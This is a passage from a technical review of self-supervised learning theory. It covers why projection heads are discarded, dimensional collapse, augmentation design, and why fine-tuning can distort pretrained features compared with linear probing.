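The steps also appear in networks far from the lazy regime. Simon and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders with projection heads on STL-10, a set of small photographs, using the Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg losses. With small starting weights and a small learning rate, the loss fell in distinct steps, each adding one dimension to the outputs. With ordinary settings the steps were less sharp, and Barlow Twins and VICReg seemed to learn a few dimensions at a time. The hidden layers gained dimensions at the same time as the output, although the theory covers only the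 output. The researchers did not immediately see steps with BYOL, another self-supervised method.

The theory is less successful at predicting which functions these networks learn. Predictions from the NTK at the start of training were poor. When the researchers used the NTK measured after training, the predicted functions captured a little over half of the space spanned by the network's 50 outputs. This is well above chance, but computing that kernel requires training the network first. The experiments therefore support the stepwise pattern much more strongly than they support the lazy account of real networks.

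### Balancing the views against the network

In the table, the views and the scale of the features jointly determine the result. *The SSL Interplay* makes this trade-off explicit for a simplified VICReg loss with a penalty λ on the squared norm of the weights W:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - f(x^+) \rVert^2 + \left\lVert \mathbb{E}[f(x) f(x)^\top] - I \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

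With β = 1 and no penalty, this is equivalent to the spectral contrastive loss that HaoChen and colleagues studied.

The solution is simplest when the views and the network have the same eigenfunctions. Each function then has an agreement, which is high if its values on two views of an image are similar, and a squared weight norm, which is the squared norm of the weights required to express it in the network. The best encoder keeps the functions with the highest values of β × agreement − λ × squared weight norm.

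In one example from the paper, three functions have agreements of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5 and costs of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.125. With β = 1 and a single output, the encoder learns the function with agreement 0.9 if λ is below 1, the one with 0.75 if λ is between 1 and 2, and the one with 0.5 if λ is between 2 and 4. Above 4, all three scores are negative and the output collapses to zero. Increasing λ strengthens the preference for simple functions, which can change what the encoder learns or stop it from learning anything.

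In a second example, closer to images, each input is a grid of numbers, all +1 or −1, and each candidate function multiplies some of them together. Cropping eliminates any product whose numbers do not fit inside one crop, and favours those whose numbers lie close together. A lazy, fully connected network favours products of only a few numbers. Cropping therefore removes the product of two distant numbers, even though the network could easily express it. The product of many neighbouring numbers survives cropping but is hard for the network to express. The paper suggests using smaller crops when a task depends on fine detail, such as telling species apart.

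*The SSL Interplay* also bounds the excess pretraining loss and the downstream error in this kernel setting. The pretraining analysis explains why using several views of each image helps. The downstream bounds hold even when the altered images used in pretraining are distributed differently from the unaltered ones given to the probe. But they assume that the downstream target fits the representation that unlimited data would produce. They therefore cover the error from limited data, but not whether a pretraining task suits a downstream one.

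### Views that produce almost any representation

The views help determine what a kernel model learns, so one can also start from a representation and work out which views would produce it. *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) does this for VICReg, Barlow Twins and the spectral contrastive loss.

A kernel model can express each of the target representation's d coordinates on the training images as a direction in feature space. For VICReg and the spectral contrastive loss, the recipe leaves φ(x) unchanged half the time and otherwise projects it onto the space spanned by these d directions. A function that uses any other direction generally gives different values for an image and its projection, so the loss penalises it. By the theorem, the smallest-norm minimiser then equals the target up to an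 invertible linear map and a shift, provided that the kernel matrix of the images is invertible and none of the target's coordinates is redundant. Barlow Twins needs a different transformation, found by solving a matrix equation.

In the two-cloud example, VICReg would learn the horizontal coordinate if the recipe set the vertical one to zero half the time. If the recipe set the horizontal coordinate to zero instead, VICReg would learn the useless vertical one.

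Feigin and colleagues tested the recipe with targets from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Across three image datasets, kernel models trained with VICReg ended at average distances of 0.14 to 0.7 from the target, compared with 120 for a random representation. They applied the alterations in feature space, where the theorem holds. An altered feature vector can only approximately be turned back into an image, and the resulting MNIST images look unlike the original digits and differ between kernels.

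Like the random-label experiment, the theorem shows that the method itself rules out little. Even if the target assigned a random number to every training photograph, suitable views would make the kernel model learn it. Constructing those views requires the target's value on every training image, so the views carry information about the target. An engineer who uses cropping and colour distortion has no such target. The theory can describe what a kernel model learns from these alterations, but it can't explain why the result is useful for recognising animals or cars, because that depends on how photographs are related to the tasks people care about.

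The paper also argues that views need not be varied or resemble real images. It cites Moutakanni and co-workers, who reached state-of-the-art results with cropping alone when they had enough data, even though cropping alone had worked badly in SimCLR. This result is better evidence about ordinary pretraining than the theorem is, because the theorem's views can be strange but are tailored to a known target.

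### When the features change

A lazy network can learn a useful output even though its hidden features hardly change, because Γ determines how it combines them. But engineers reuse an encoder for its learned hidden features, which this explanation leaves out.

A small model shows how learning the features can change the result. In this model, Γ has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.5, the encoder's only output is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, and the weights start at 0.000002 and 0.000001. If the model is linear in its weights, which corresponds to lazy training, both weights end at about 0.58, along the leading eigenvector. If each weight is instead a product of two trainable numbers, w_j = a_j v_j, with a_j = v_j at the start, larger weights change faster, and training ends with w₁ near 1 and about 500 times as large as w₂. The product model therefore selects φ₁ where the linear model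 averages the two features, even though both reach zero loss on the same views.

Theorems about feature learning in self-supervised networks cover particular settings. Esser and colleagues describe work by Wen and Li, who characterise the features that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network learns from paired views. Their data models include sparse coding, in which each input combines a few of many hidden features, and a model in which some features are stronger than others. Tian analyses how contrastive training proceeds under an optimisation scheme that updates coordinates separately.

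Theorists have shown that learning features can be an advantage when training uses labels. For example, trained networks with one hidden layer need far fewer parameters than kernel models to learn the product of k signs hidden among many inputs. Esser and colleagues pose as an open question whether a nonlinear network trained on paired views rather than labels also recovers a hidden signal provably better than a kernel model.

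## Why do the layers that are thrown away matter?

In SimCLR, the loss uses only the projection head's output z, yet a linear probe on ImageNet scores over ten points higher with h, the representation before the head, than with z. This seems to be mainly because the last layers specialise in matching views of the same image, while the layers before them keep information that other tasks need. The main theorems about this cover simple, mostly linear networks, not the deep nonlinear ones that engineers use.

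### When does discarding the head help?

In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 encoders with several self-supervised losses and fitted a linear probe at each layer. On ImageNet, the probe scored up to 30 points higher on the encoder's output than on the projection head's. This gap can't come from squeezing the representation into a shorter vector, because the representation and every layer of the head had 2,048 dimensions. With a vision transformer, the gap was up to 20 points. For Barlow Twins, the gap was small at first and widened after about ten passes through the data.

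When Bordes and colleagues trained the same architecture on ImageNet labels, the result reversed, and the probe did best on the last layer and clearly worse on the encoder's output. They therefore suspected that the gap depends on how well the pretraining task matches the downstream task.

One experiment tested whether the choice of matching pairs matters by keeping SimCLR's loss and architecture and changing only the pairs. When any two photographs of the same class counted as a match, the head's output beat the encoder's on ImageNet. In a version without labels, each photograph's match was its nearest neighbour according to another pretrained model. This made the gap between the head's output and the encoder's considerably smaller on several downstream tasks. Together, these results are strong evidence that the choice of pairs matters.

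Removing the last layers also helps supervised networks when the downstream task differs from the training task. In *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, then trained probes to recognise either those classes or the 100 finer classes within them.

| Training loss | Probe's task | Accuracy before the head | Accuracy after the head |
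|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, matching images of the same class | 20 broad classes | 55.2% | 53.6% |
| Contrastive, matching images of the same class | 100 fine classes | 36.0% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary supervised | 20 broad classes | 53.1% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary supervised | 100 fine classes | 33.7% | 29.7% |

The head makes little difference on the training task but costs 4 to 10 points on the finer one.

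Keeping the first layer of the head sometimes works better than discarding the whole head. With SimCLR, Bordes and colleagues got the best ImageNet result from the encoder's output when they used all the labels. The head's first layer did better when they used 1% of the labels, and on satellite images and computer-drawn scenes. A supervised network tested on distorted ImageNet photographs had an average error of 63.3% at the encoder's output, 58.0% at the head's first layer and 59.0% at its last.

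Probe accuracy on the encoder's output doesn't always change with probe accuracy on the projection head's output. Changing SimCLR's temperature or Barlow Twins' learning rate hardly affected the first but greatly affected the second. An engineer who compares settings by probe accuracy on the head's output could therefore choose badly.

### The guarantees describe the discarded layer

The guarantees for probes, such as those by Arora and colleagues and by HaoChen and colleagues, apply to the vector that enters the loss, which is z in SimCLR.

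If the head is linear, any upper bound on the error of the best linear probe on its output z also holds for the best one on its input h. Suppose z = Wh for some matrix W. A probe with weights v on z computes v·(Wh), which equals (Wᵀv)·h, so it is also a linear probe on h. The best linear probe on h is therefore at least as good as the best one on z, but the bound can't explain why h is so much better.

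Even this argument fails with a nonlinear head. Suppose h has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the class depends on whether they are equal. A head with two ReLU units can compute |h₁ + h₂|, which is 2 when they are equal and 0 when they are not. A probe on z is then always right, but a linear probe on h gets at most three of the four combinations right. A theorem that covers only z therefore can't rule out that a linear probe on h will fail.

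A low loss also places few limits on h. If we divide one coordinate of h by 1,000 and multiply the head's weights on it by 1,000, z and the loss stay the same. A probe on h could undo this change with unlimited labels, but might miss the shrunken coordinate if labels are few. Saunshi and colleagues showed that encoders with the same loss can be very different, and the head allows them to differ even more. To explain the quality of h, a theory has to account for how training divides the computation between the encoder and the head.

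### What the head removes

SimCLR's views of a photograph differ in crop and colour, so training lowers the loss by making the outputs depend less on position and colour. To test whether the head removes this information, Bordes and colleagues used computer-generated scenes in which they controlled the rotation of an object, the colour of the floor, and the position and colour of a lamp. In a network trained with SimCLR, all of these properties were easier to predict before the head than after it. The object's rotation was easiest to predict from the encoder's last block and the lamp's colour from the block before that, so the network starts to specialise for its training task inside the encoder.

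This explanation fits the experiment with changed pairs. If any two photographs of the same class count as a match, removing information that identifies the class does not help to lower the loss. Bordes and colleagues also trained an image generator to draw pictures from the outputs of each layer. With ordinary SimCLR views, the last layers of the head seemed to have lost information about a dog's breed, but with pairs from the same class, the breed was still recognisable in pictures drawn from the last layer.

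More recent work suggests that the head does more than remove information. One crop of a dining scene may show a fork and another a plate, and the loss then pulls their outputs together. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, estimated that about 15% of ImageNet view pairs show different kinds of object. Their estimate relies on a classifier's predictions, which may be unreliable for small crops. But if it is roughly right, views cross between classes more often than is ideal for the theory of augmentation graphs.

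They then cut single objects out of their backgrounds and fed them to pretrained networks. At each layer, they compared the similarity between categories with how often those categories appear together in photographs of everyday scenes. They also measured how often an image was closer to another image of its own category than to images of other categories. The DINO model in the table is an earlier version of DINOv3.

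| Model | Rank correlation with co-occurrence, encoder | The same, best head layer | Category accuracy, encoder | Category accuracy, last head layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B | 0.090 | 0.334 | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 0.035 | 0.223 | 89.9% | 71.7% |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 0.026 | 0.168 | 87.4% | 72.8% |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 0.015 | 0.137 | 90.0% | 78.6% |

The encoders are better at separating categories, and the heads are better at grouping objects that occur together. These tasks are mismatched because a layer that puts forks near plates is less suited to telling them apart. But the head's early and middle layers reflect co-occurrence better than its last layer, whose correlation with co-occurrence was −0.049 in BYOL. The low accuracy of z must therefore have other causes too.

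Aubret and colleagues also tested whether co-occurrence helps the encoder. They randomly divided the ImageNet classes into 300 groups and, 30% of the time, matched an image with one from a different class in its group. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by up to 5.52%, although accuracy fell when they mixed classes more often. The guarantee by HaoChen and colleagues doesn't explain this gain, because it gets weaker as more pairs cross between classes.

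Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, propose that a good head should pass on only the information that the loss needs. Let Y be the label, R the target that tells the loss which views match, and I the mutual information. Their main theorem is

$$I(Y; h) \ge I(h; R) - I(h; z) + I(R; Y)$$

They conclude that a head should reduce I(h; z), the information it passes on, but the theorem is too weak to support this. Its proof assumes a chain in which Y influences h, h influences z, and z influences R. Information can only be lost along such a chain, so I(h; z) is at least I(h; R), and the right-hand side of the theorem's inequality can never exceed I(R; Y). But the same rule already guarantees that I(Y; h) is at least I(R; Y), whatever the head does. The chain is also doubtful, because the program decides which views match before the network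 sees them.

The upper bound is more informative because it shows that h can contain more information about the label than z only to the extent that the head discards information. It doesn't show that the discarded information is useful.

The experiments support the idea better than the theorem does. Ouyang and colleagues restricted the head in three ways and tested each on three image datasets with SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons, by 0.26 to 3.99 points. The largest gain came from a head that keeps only its most active units, which raised Barlow Twins' accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.16% to 68.15%. Accuracy fell again when they made the restrictions too strong.

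### Why the encoder keeps what the head removes

If the loss rewards removing information, we need to explain why the encoder doesn't remove it too. Part of the answer comes from research on dimensional collapse, in which a network's outputs vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) reports it in SimCLR's 128-number output z, even though the loss pushes different photographs apart. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports the same problem on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

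Jing and colleagues identify two causes in linear networks. In a network with one layer W, training follows

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W(\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1)$$

where Σ₀ measures how much different photographs vary in each direction and Σ₁ measures how much views of the same photograph vary. If the views vary more than the photographs in some direction, the weights in that direction shrink towards zero. The theorem treats both matrices as fixed, although they change during training.

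The other cause requires at least two layers, but it operates even when the alterations are weak. Once the two layers have aligned, a direction with weight σ in each layer grows at a rate proportional to σ³, so strong directions grow proportionally faster than weak ones. Suppose the product of the two layers' weights is 0.04 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and both have a growth constant of 1. At t = 12 the products are 1.0 and 0.013, so their ratio has risen from 4 to 76. With a single layer it would have stayed at 4. The earlier model whose weights were products of two numbers has the same kind of implicit bias.

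When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, the encoder's representation collapsed without a head but not with one, which helps explain why training with a head gives a better encoder. However, the number of dimensions alone can't explain the results when the training pairs are changed. Matching photographs of the same class draws whole classes together and removes a lot of variation, yet the head's output then works better on ImageNet than the encoder's.

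Xue and colleagues bring the downstream task into the analysis. They study a linear encoder W₁ followed by a linear head W₂, trained with the spectral contrastive loss. That loss depends only on the product W₂W₁. They prove that the smallest weights with the lowest loss satisfy

$$W_1 W_1^\top = W_2^\top W_2$$

If the starting weights have this balance, training with infinitesimally small steps preserves it. Both layers then multiply each feature by the same factor, so if the whole network multiplies a feature by c, the encoder multiplies it by √c.

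Their inputs consist of independent features. Feature i is +φᵢ or −φᵢ, each view gives it a random sign with probability αᵢ, and each view also adds noise of variance s. If the network has enough outputs to keep the feature, its weight after the head is

$$c_i = \frac{(1 - \alpha_i)\,\varphi_i}{\varphi_i^2 + s}$$

Suppose there are two features, shape and colour, both with φ = 1 and no added noise. The views never change the shape but randomise the colour with probability 0.96. The weights after the head are then 1 for shape and 0.04 for colour, and the weights before it are their square roots, 1 and 0.2.

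Xue and colleagues compare the layers using a standard bound in which the number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to r, the squared length of the representation divided by the squared margin between the classes.

| Layer | Weight of shape | Weight of colour | r if the label is the shape | r if the label is the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the head | 1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 26 |
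| After the head | 1 | 0.04 | 1.002 | 626 |

If the task depends on colour, the bound requires about 24 times as many labels after the head as before it. If the task depends on shape, the layer after the head is slightly better. The model therefore reproduces the reversal that Bordes and colleagues found when they changed the pairs. It may also explain why a layer of the head was best with 1% of the ImageNet labels. With few labels, it helps if the features that identify the classes already have large weights.

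The formula also predicts that a feature's weight is greatest when φ² equals s, so a very strong feature gets a small weight, just as a very weak one does. Xue and colleagues tested this by pasting handwritten digits onto CIFAR-10 photographs and training a probe to read the digits. As they made the digits more visible during pretraining, the probe's accuracy on features taken after the head rose and then fell, while its accuracy on features taken before the head hardly changed. When they left the digit out of one view more often, the gap in accuracy between the layers widened.

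But the linear model can't explain the gap on ImageNet when the probe has all 1.28 million labels. In that model, both layers contain the same features, so the two probes would do equally well with unlimited labels. The gap would remain only if the head removed some features completely.

Xue and colleagues prove that the encoder of a small nonlinear network can keep a feature that the head discards. Each feature passes separately through two layers, the encoder and then the head, and each layer outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The views completely randomise one feature, so any output that depends on it raises the loss. Training lowers the feature's weights and raises the thresholds until the head outputs zero for it. The feature's gradient is then zero in both layers, so the encoder stops removing it. For example, if the thresholds start at 0.01 and the feature's weights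 start at 0.5 in the encoder and 0.1 in the head, the encoder's output for the feature is still at least 0.1 after training. A probe on the encoder's output h can therefore use the feature, but a probe on the head's output z can't, however many labels there are.

Weight decay undermines this result, because it slowly shrinks any weight that does not help lower the loss. Xue and colleagues estimate that a typical weight decay of 10⁻⁶ shrinks such a weight by only 0.01% in 100 passes through the data, but they count one reduction per pass, and weight decay acts at every step. SimCLR's default settings on ImageNet take about 31,000 steps in 100 passes, so the same reasoning gives a reduction of about 3%, which is still small. In the experiment with digits, heavy weight decay removed and even reversed the encoder's advantage.

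To test their explanation more directly, Xue and colleagues replaced the trainable head with a fixed one that divides the k-th coordinate by κ^{k−1}. For the digits they used κ = 1.05, so the 100th coordinate enters the loss at less than 1% of its size. A probe then identified the digits with 97.3% accuracy, the same as with a trained head, compared with 77.0% with no head. On the fine classes of CIFAR-100, the fixed head provided about 60% of the trained head's gain with the contrastive loss and about a third with ordinary supervised training. Unequal weighting therefore seems to account for much of the benefit, though Xue and colleagues attribute all or most of it to this weighting.

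### How a linear head can change a probe's accuracy

Gui, Ma and Zhong (2023), in *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning*, ask why even a linear head affects the probe, when any linear probe on z is also a linear probe on h. They keep the encoder fixed and assume that its outputs form two bell-shaped clouds, centred at μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction. Each view adds noise of variance a. Let m be the squared length of μ. For an approximation of SimCLR's loss, the best linear head changes its behaviour at the temperature

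$$\tau^* = \frac{2m}{(1 + a + m)\ln(1 + 2a)}$$

Above this temperature, the head keeps only the signal, which is the direction of μ that separates the classes. Below it, the head spreads its weight over other directions, leaving very little for the signal at low temperatures. With m = 25 and a = 1, the threshold is about 1.7, far above the temperature of 0.1 that gave SimCLR its best probe result in the earlier table. At 0.1, the signal direction gets about 0.5% of the head's total squared weight. An even split across 50 dimensions would give it 2%, so the head weakens the signal relative to a typical direction. In 512 dimensions, an even split would give it only 0.2%, so the same head would strengthen it.

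If the views vary more in one direction, the best head at low temperatures removes that direction completely, even if it partly overlaps with the signal. This is a simple case of the head discarding information that the alterations change.

The effect on the probe depends on the amount of labelled data. Gui and colleagues prove that when there are many more labels than coordinates, stretching or shrinking the signal makes almost no difference, unless the probe has a very heavy penalty on its weights. With fewer labels, a plane can separate the training examples perfectly, and training tends towards the maximum-margin classifier. That classifier favours small weights, but the probe needs large weights to use a shrunken signal. The error therefore rises as the head shrinks the signal and falls as the head stretches it.

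In a test of a linear head on a frozen ResNet-18, using small photographs from STL-10, a probe on the head's output z did better at higher temperatures. This agrees with Bordes and colleagues' finding that accuracy after the head is sensitive to training settings. But a probe with 2,048 coordinates and all the ImageNet labels is much closer to the case where the theory predicts almost no effect. The theory also can't explain why training with a head produces a better encoder, because the encoder is fixed, as Xue and colleagues point out.

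### Do recent methods still need a head?

Most recent self-supervised methods still train with a projection head of several layers, according to Aubret and colleagues. They couldn't test DINOv2 because its developers did not release the head's weights.

Some methods work without a trainable head. Jing and colleagues designed DirectCLR, which applies the loss to only part of the representation. On ImageNet, it beat SimCLR with a linear head, but Chen and colleagues had already found that a nonlinear head works better than a linear one. Bordes and colleagues attribute DirectCLR's performance mostly to the ResNet's shortcut connections, which carry information past some of its layers.

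LeJEPA, a method from 2025, trains the network's features to follow a bell-shaped distribution with equal variance in every direction. This should prevent dimensional collapse wherever the method applies it, which removes one reason for having a head, but the mismatch between matching views and recognising objects remains. The experiments with changed pairs suggest that better pairs would reduce the need for a head more than a better safeguard against collapse would, though such pairs are hard to find without labels.

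### Has theory ignored the head?

The complaint was fair when theorists proved the main guarantees for probes, and it still applies to those guarantees. As late as 2025, Ouyang and colleagues remarked that information-theoretic analyses usually overlook the head. But the complaint no longer applies to the field as a whole. Besides the work on contrastive losses, Xue and colleagues cite several papers on non-contrastive methods that found extra layers can reduce dimensional collapse.

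None of these theorems about the head shows that, when a deep encoder is trained with a nonlinear head on realistic views, a linear probe must do better on h than on z, or predicts how much better. The theorems on collapse and unequal weighting cover an encoder and head trained together, but mainly in linear networks. In the nonlinear theorem by Xue and colleagues, the network never mixes features, although combining simple features into complex ones is much of what a deep encoder does. The information bounds apply to any network, but they concern the amount of information in h, and a linear probe may be unable to use that information.

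These analyses also don't show an engineer where to cut the network. Xue and colleagues extend their linear analysis to 12 layers and find that the best layer can be anywhere from the bottom to the top. The best layer depends on how much weight pretraining gives to the features the task needs, and on how strong the other features are in the downstream data. They consider predicting the best layer of a real network very challenging. Bordes and colleagues recommend training probes at several layers and comparing them.

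## Why do most guarantees stop at a frozen encoder?

Most guarantees assume that the layers an engineer keeps stay frozen. This makes the proofs much easier, because the labels affect only the probe, which is small and simple to train. Fine-tuning lets the labels change every weight, so the result depends on where training starts and what path it takes, and the network may again be able to memorise wrong labels. Engineers often fine-tune anyway because it usually improves accuracy on new examples from the same source, but when the source changes, a fine-tuned network can do much worse than a probe.

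### What freezing makes easy

A probe outputs v·h(x), where the representation h(x) is fixed and training chooses only the weights v. The usual losses, such as squared error and logistic loss, are convex in v, which means the loss midway between two choices of v is never above the average of their losses. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck at a poor solution, and least squares has a formula for the best v.

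Fine-tuning trains the encoder together with a linear output layer, which does the same job as a probe. The loss is no longer convex, even in the simplest case. Suppose the encoder multiplies its input by b, the output layer multiplies the result by v, and the right output for an input of 1 is 1. The loss is (vb − 1)², which is 0 at v = b = 1 and at v = b = −1, but 1 at their midpoint, v = b = 0. The gradient is also zero at the midpoint, so training would stall there.

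A non-convex loss can have many solutions that fit the training data equally well. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) points out that fine-tuning and training from random weights minimise the same loss and differ only in where they start. Yet on Caltech-101, fine-tuning SimCLR's encoder beat training from random weights by more than 20 points. A theorem based only on the loss and the functions a network can represent must give both methods the same guarantee.

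### The memorisation bound becomes useless

*For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (Bansal et al.) excludes fine-tuning in a footnote. It proves that a probe memorises few wrong labels if its complexity C is small compared with the number of training examples. The inequality would still hold with fine-tuning if C measured how much the whole network's errors depend on the errors in the labels. But we would no longer have reason to expect C to be small, because the encoder's weights could store the wrong labels too.

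Suppose the noisy-label experiment has ten classes and 50,000 training examples, 5% of the labels are redrawn at random, and a fine-tuned network fits every label. About 4.5% of the labels are then wrong. The network predicts the true label for 95.5% of the training examples but for none of the mislabelled ones, so the memorisation gap is 0.955. C is about 14,000 nats, which makes the theorem's upper bound on the gap about 7.5. That bound is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1.

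Such a network may still predict very well. Kumar and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, where it reached 98% accuracy, compared with 94% without pretraining. If it fits all its training labels with and without the noise, its true generalisation gap is 2 points. Its robustness gap is 4.5 points, its memorisation gap 95.5 and its rationality gap −98. The bound counts the negative rationality gap as zero, so it comes to 100 points, the same as for a network that guesses on every new image.

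Stopping early or using a small learning rate can keep fine-tuning from fitting every wrong label, which may keep the memorisation gap much lower. But a theorist would then have to prove that training stops before the wrong labels have much effect on the weights, and that proof isn't needed if the encoder is frozen.

### A guarantee has to describe the starting point

One way to use the pretrained starting point is to consider only networks close to it. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, limit how far each layer can move from its pretrained weights. They then bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks within those limits, which can be far smaller than that of all networks with the same architecture. The penalty in the bound shrinks as the limits tighten.

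The penalty also includes twice the limit on the size of each layer's weights, multiplied together over all the layers. If every limit is 1, this product is about 262,000 for 18 layers, so the bound is informative only if the permitted distances are tiny. The theorem requires the pretrained weights to be independent of the fine-tuning data. This excludes the standard ImageNet test, where both stages use the same photographs.

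A PAC-Bayes bound can include the starting point in another way, by centring the reference distribution P on the pretrained weights. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) does this and considers how much small random changes to the fine-tuned weights affect the predictions.

A useful guarantee has to describe the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights as well as the distance. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) shows that even in linear regression, the error depends on how the difference between the old and new tasks lines up with the directions in which the data vary.

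### A linear network that learns the wrong output weight

A small example shows why direction matters. Inputs have three coordinates, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Pretraining produces an encoder with the single output h = 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ + x₃, which is close to the correct output. The two labelled examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with the label 1, so the labels give no information about how the output depends on x₃.

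Write b₁, b₂ and b₃ for the encoder's weights and v for the output weight. A probe can change only v. Its best choice is 0.96, which fits neither example exactly. Fine-tuning can also change b₁ and b₂, but b₃ never moves, because x₃ is zero in both examples and its gradient is therefore zero. With infinitesimally small steps, training keeps b₁² + b₂² − v² constant. An exact fit requires vb₁ = vb₂ = 1, so if the output weight starts at v₀, it ends at the positive solution of

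$$\frac{2}{v^2} - v^2 = 2.08 - v_0^2$$

where 2.08 is 1.2² + 0.8². The table compares the probe with fine-tuning from three starting values.

| Method | Final b₁ and b₂ | Final v | Output for (1, 0, 0) | Output for (0, 1, 0) | Output for (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.20 and 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning from v₀ = 0 | 1.18 and 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
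| Fine-tuning from v₀ = 3 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 2.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.68 |
| Fine-tuning from the probe's v₀ = 0.96 | 1.03 and 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

All three fine-tuned networks fit the labelled examples perfectly, but they give very different outputs for (0, 0, 1), where the right answer is 1. Training adjusts v to suit the new values of b₁ and b₂, while b₃ keeps its old value. Starting from the probe's output weight avoids most of this error, because v is already nearly right and the encoder needs only a small correction.

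### Feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues call this effect feature distortion and prove that it occurs in two-layer linear networks of any size. If the encoder is a matrix B and the output is v·(Bx), every gradient step changes each row of B by a linear combination of the training inputs. An input perpendicular to all of them therefore keeps its pretrained representation. Such inputs always exist when there are fewer labelled examples than input dimensions.

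Suppose the pretrained features are perfect and the output layer starts at zero or at random. Under mild conditions on the data, the probe has no error on inputs from outside the training distribution, but fine-tuning has some error at every moment of training, so stopping early can't make it match the probe. The proof uses the same kind of conserved quantity as the example. If v changes enough to suit the untouched directions, the encoder must also change a lot in the directions that the training data cover, which causes errors there. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on new examples from the training distribution because it can correct the features.

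The theorem shows that the error exists, but not that it is large. With 100 features, true weights of total length 1, test inputs of variance 1 in every direction and an output layer that starts at zero, the theorem's lower bound on the squared error is at most about 0.0006, while always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The theoretical case for starting from the probe's weights is also incomplete. Kumar and colleagues prove that this prevents distortion, but their proof covers only perfect features, for which the probe already has no error for fine-tuning to correct.

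The experiments are much stronger evidence that the problem matters in practice. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned and probed several pretrained encoders, including MoCo v2 and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten others that had the same classes but different kinds of images.

| Test images | Fine-tuning | Probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
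|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training, average of 6 datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Different source, average of 10 datasets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet: train on sketches, test on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1: new photographs collected much like CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

The probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten datasets from different sources. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which researchers designed to resemble the training data closely. DomainNet and two unusual versions of the ImageNet test, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, account for most of the average difference between the two methods.

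Kumar and colleagues then tested whether distortion was the cause. Even when they chose the stopping point and learning rate using the test images from the different sources, which an engineer would not normally have, fine-tuning averaged only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the probe. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the representations of images from the training source by an average of 0.0188 and those from the other source by 0.0167. When fine-tuning started from the probe's weights, the representations moved only about 6% as far.

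The features of images from the training source moved farther than those of images from the other source, which agrees with the theory. But the other images' features still moved almost 90% as far, which doesn't fit the simple picture in which they stay still. A deep network uses mostly the same weights to process both kinds of image, so a linear model probably exaggerates how separately their features change.

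The probe's advantage also depends on good features. With MoCo v1, an older encoder, fine-tuning beat the probe by 71% to 66% on Living-17's new source.

### Does probing first always help?

Language models provided a later test. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, fine-tuned a transformer called RoBERTa on 13 text classification datasets. Probing first again gave better accuracy and changed the features less. They also found a second reason for this. In the lazy approximation, one step of fine-tuning changes the representation of an input x by

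$$\varepsilon \sum_i K_h(x, x_i)\, V^\top \delta_i$$

where ε is the learning rate, K_h is the encoder's own NTK, V contains the output weights, and δ_i is the difference between the right answer for example i and the predicted probabilities. Probing makes δ_i smaller because the predictions start out better, as Kumar and colleagues argued. But it also makes V much larger. On a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the size of V rose from 0.78 to 31.

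Large output weights reduce the change in features because the output is V times the representation. If V is ten times as large, the representation has to change only about a tenth as much to produce the same change in output. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled V before fine-tuning, larger weights almost always led to smaller feature changes. The large weights also made some predictions overconfident, but dividing the outputs by a constant largely corrected this. Their analysis assumes the lazy regime and a single pass through the data, so it describes the beginning of fine-tuning better than the end.

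Probing first may only delay distortion if the task requires a feature that the encoder lacks. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) trained a small network that started with 20 of the 21 features the task required. Probing produced output weights that partly made up for the missing feature. Once the network began to learn that feature, those weights had to change, and the old features changed with them. Test error was low at first but later rose, and the distortion was eventually about as large as with ordinary fine-tuning.

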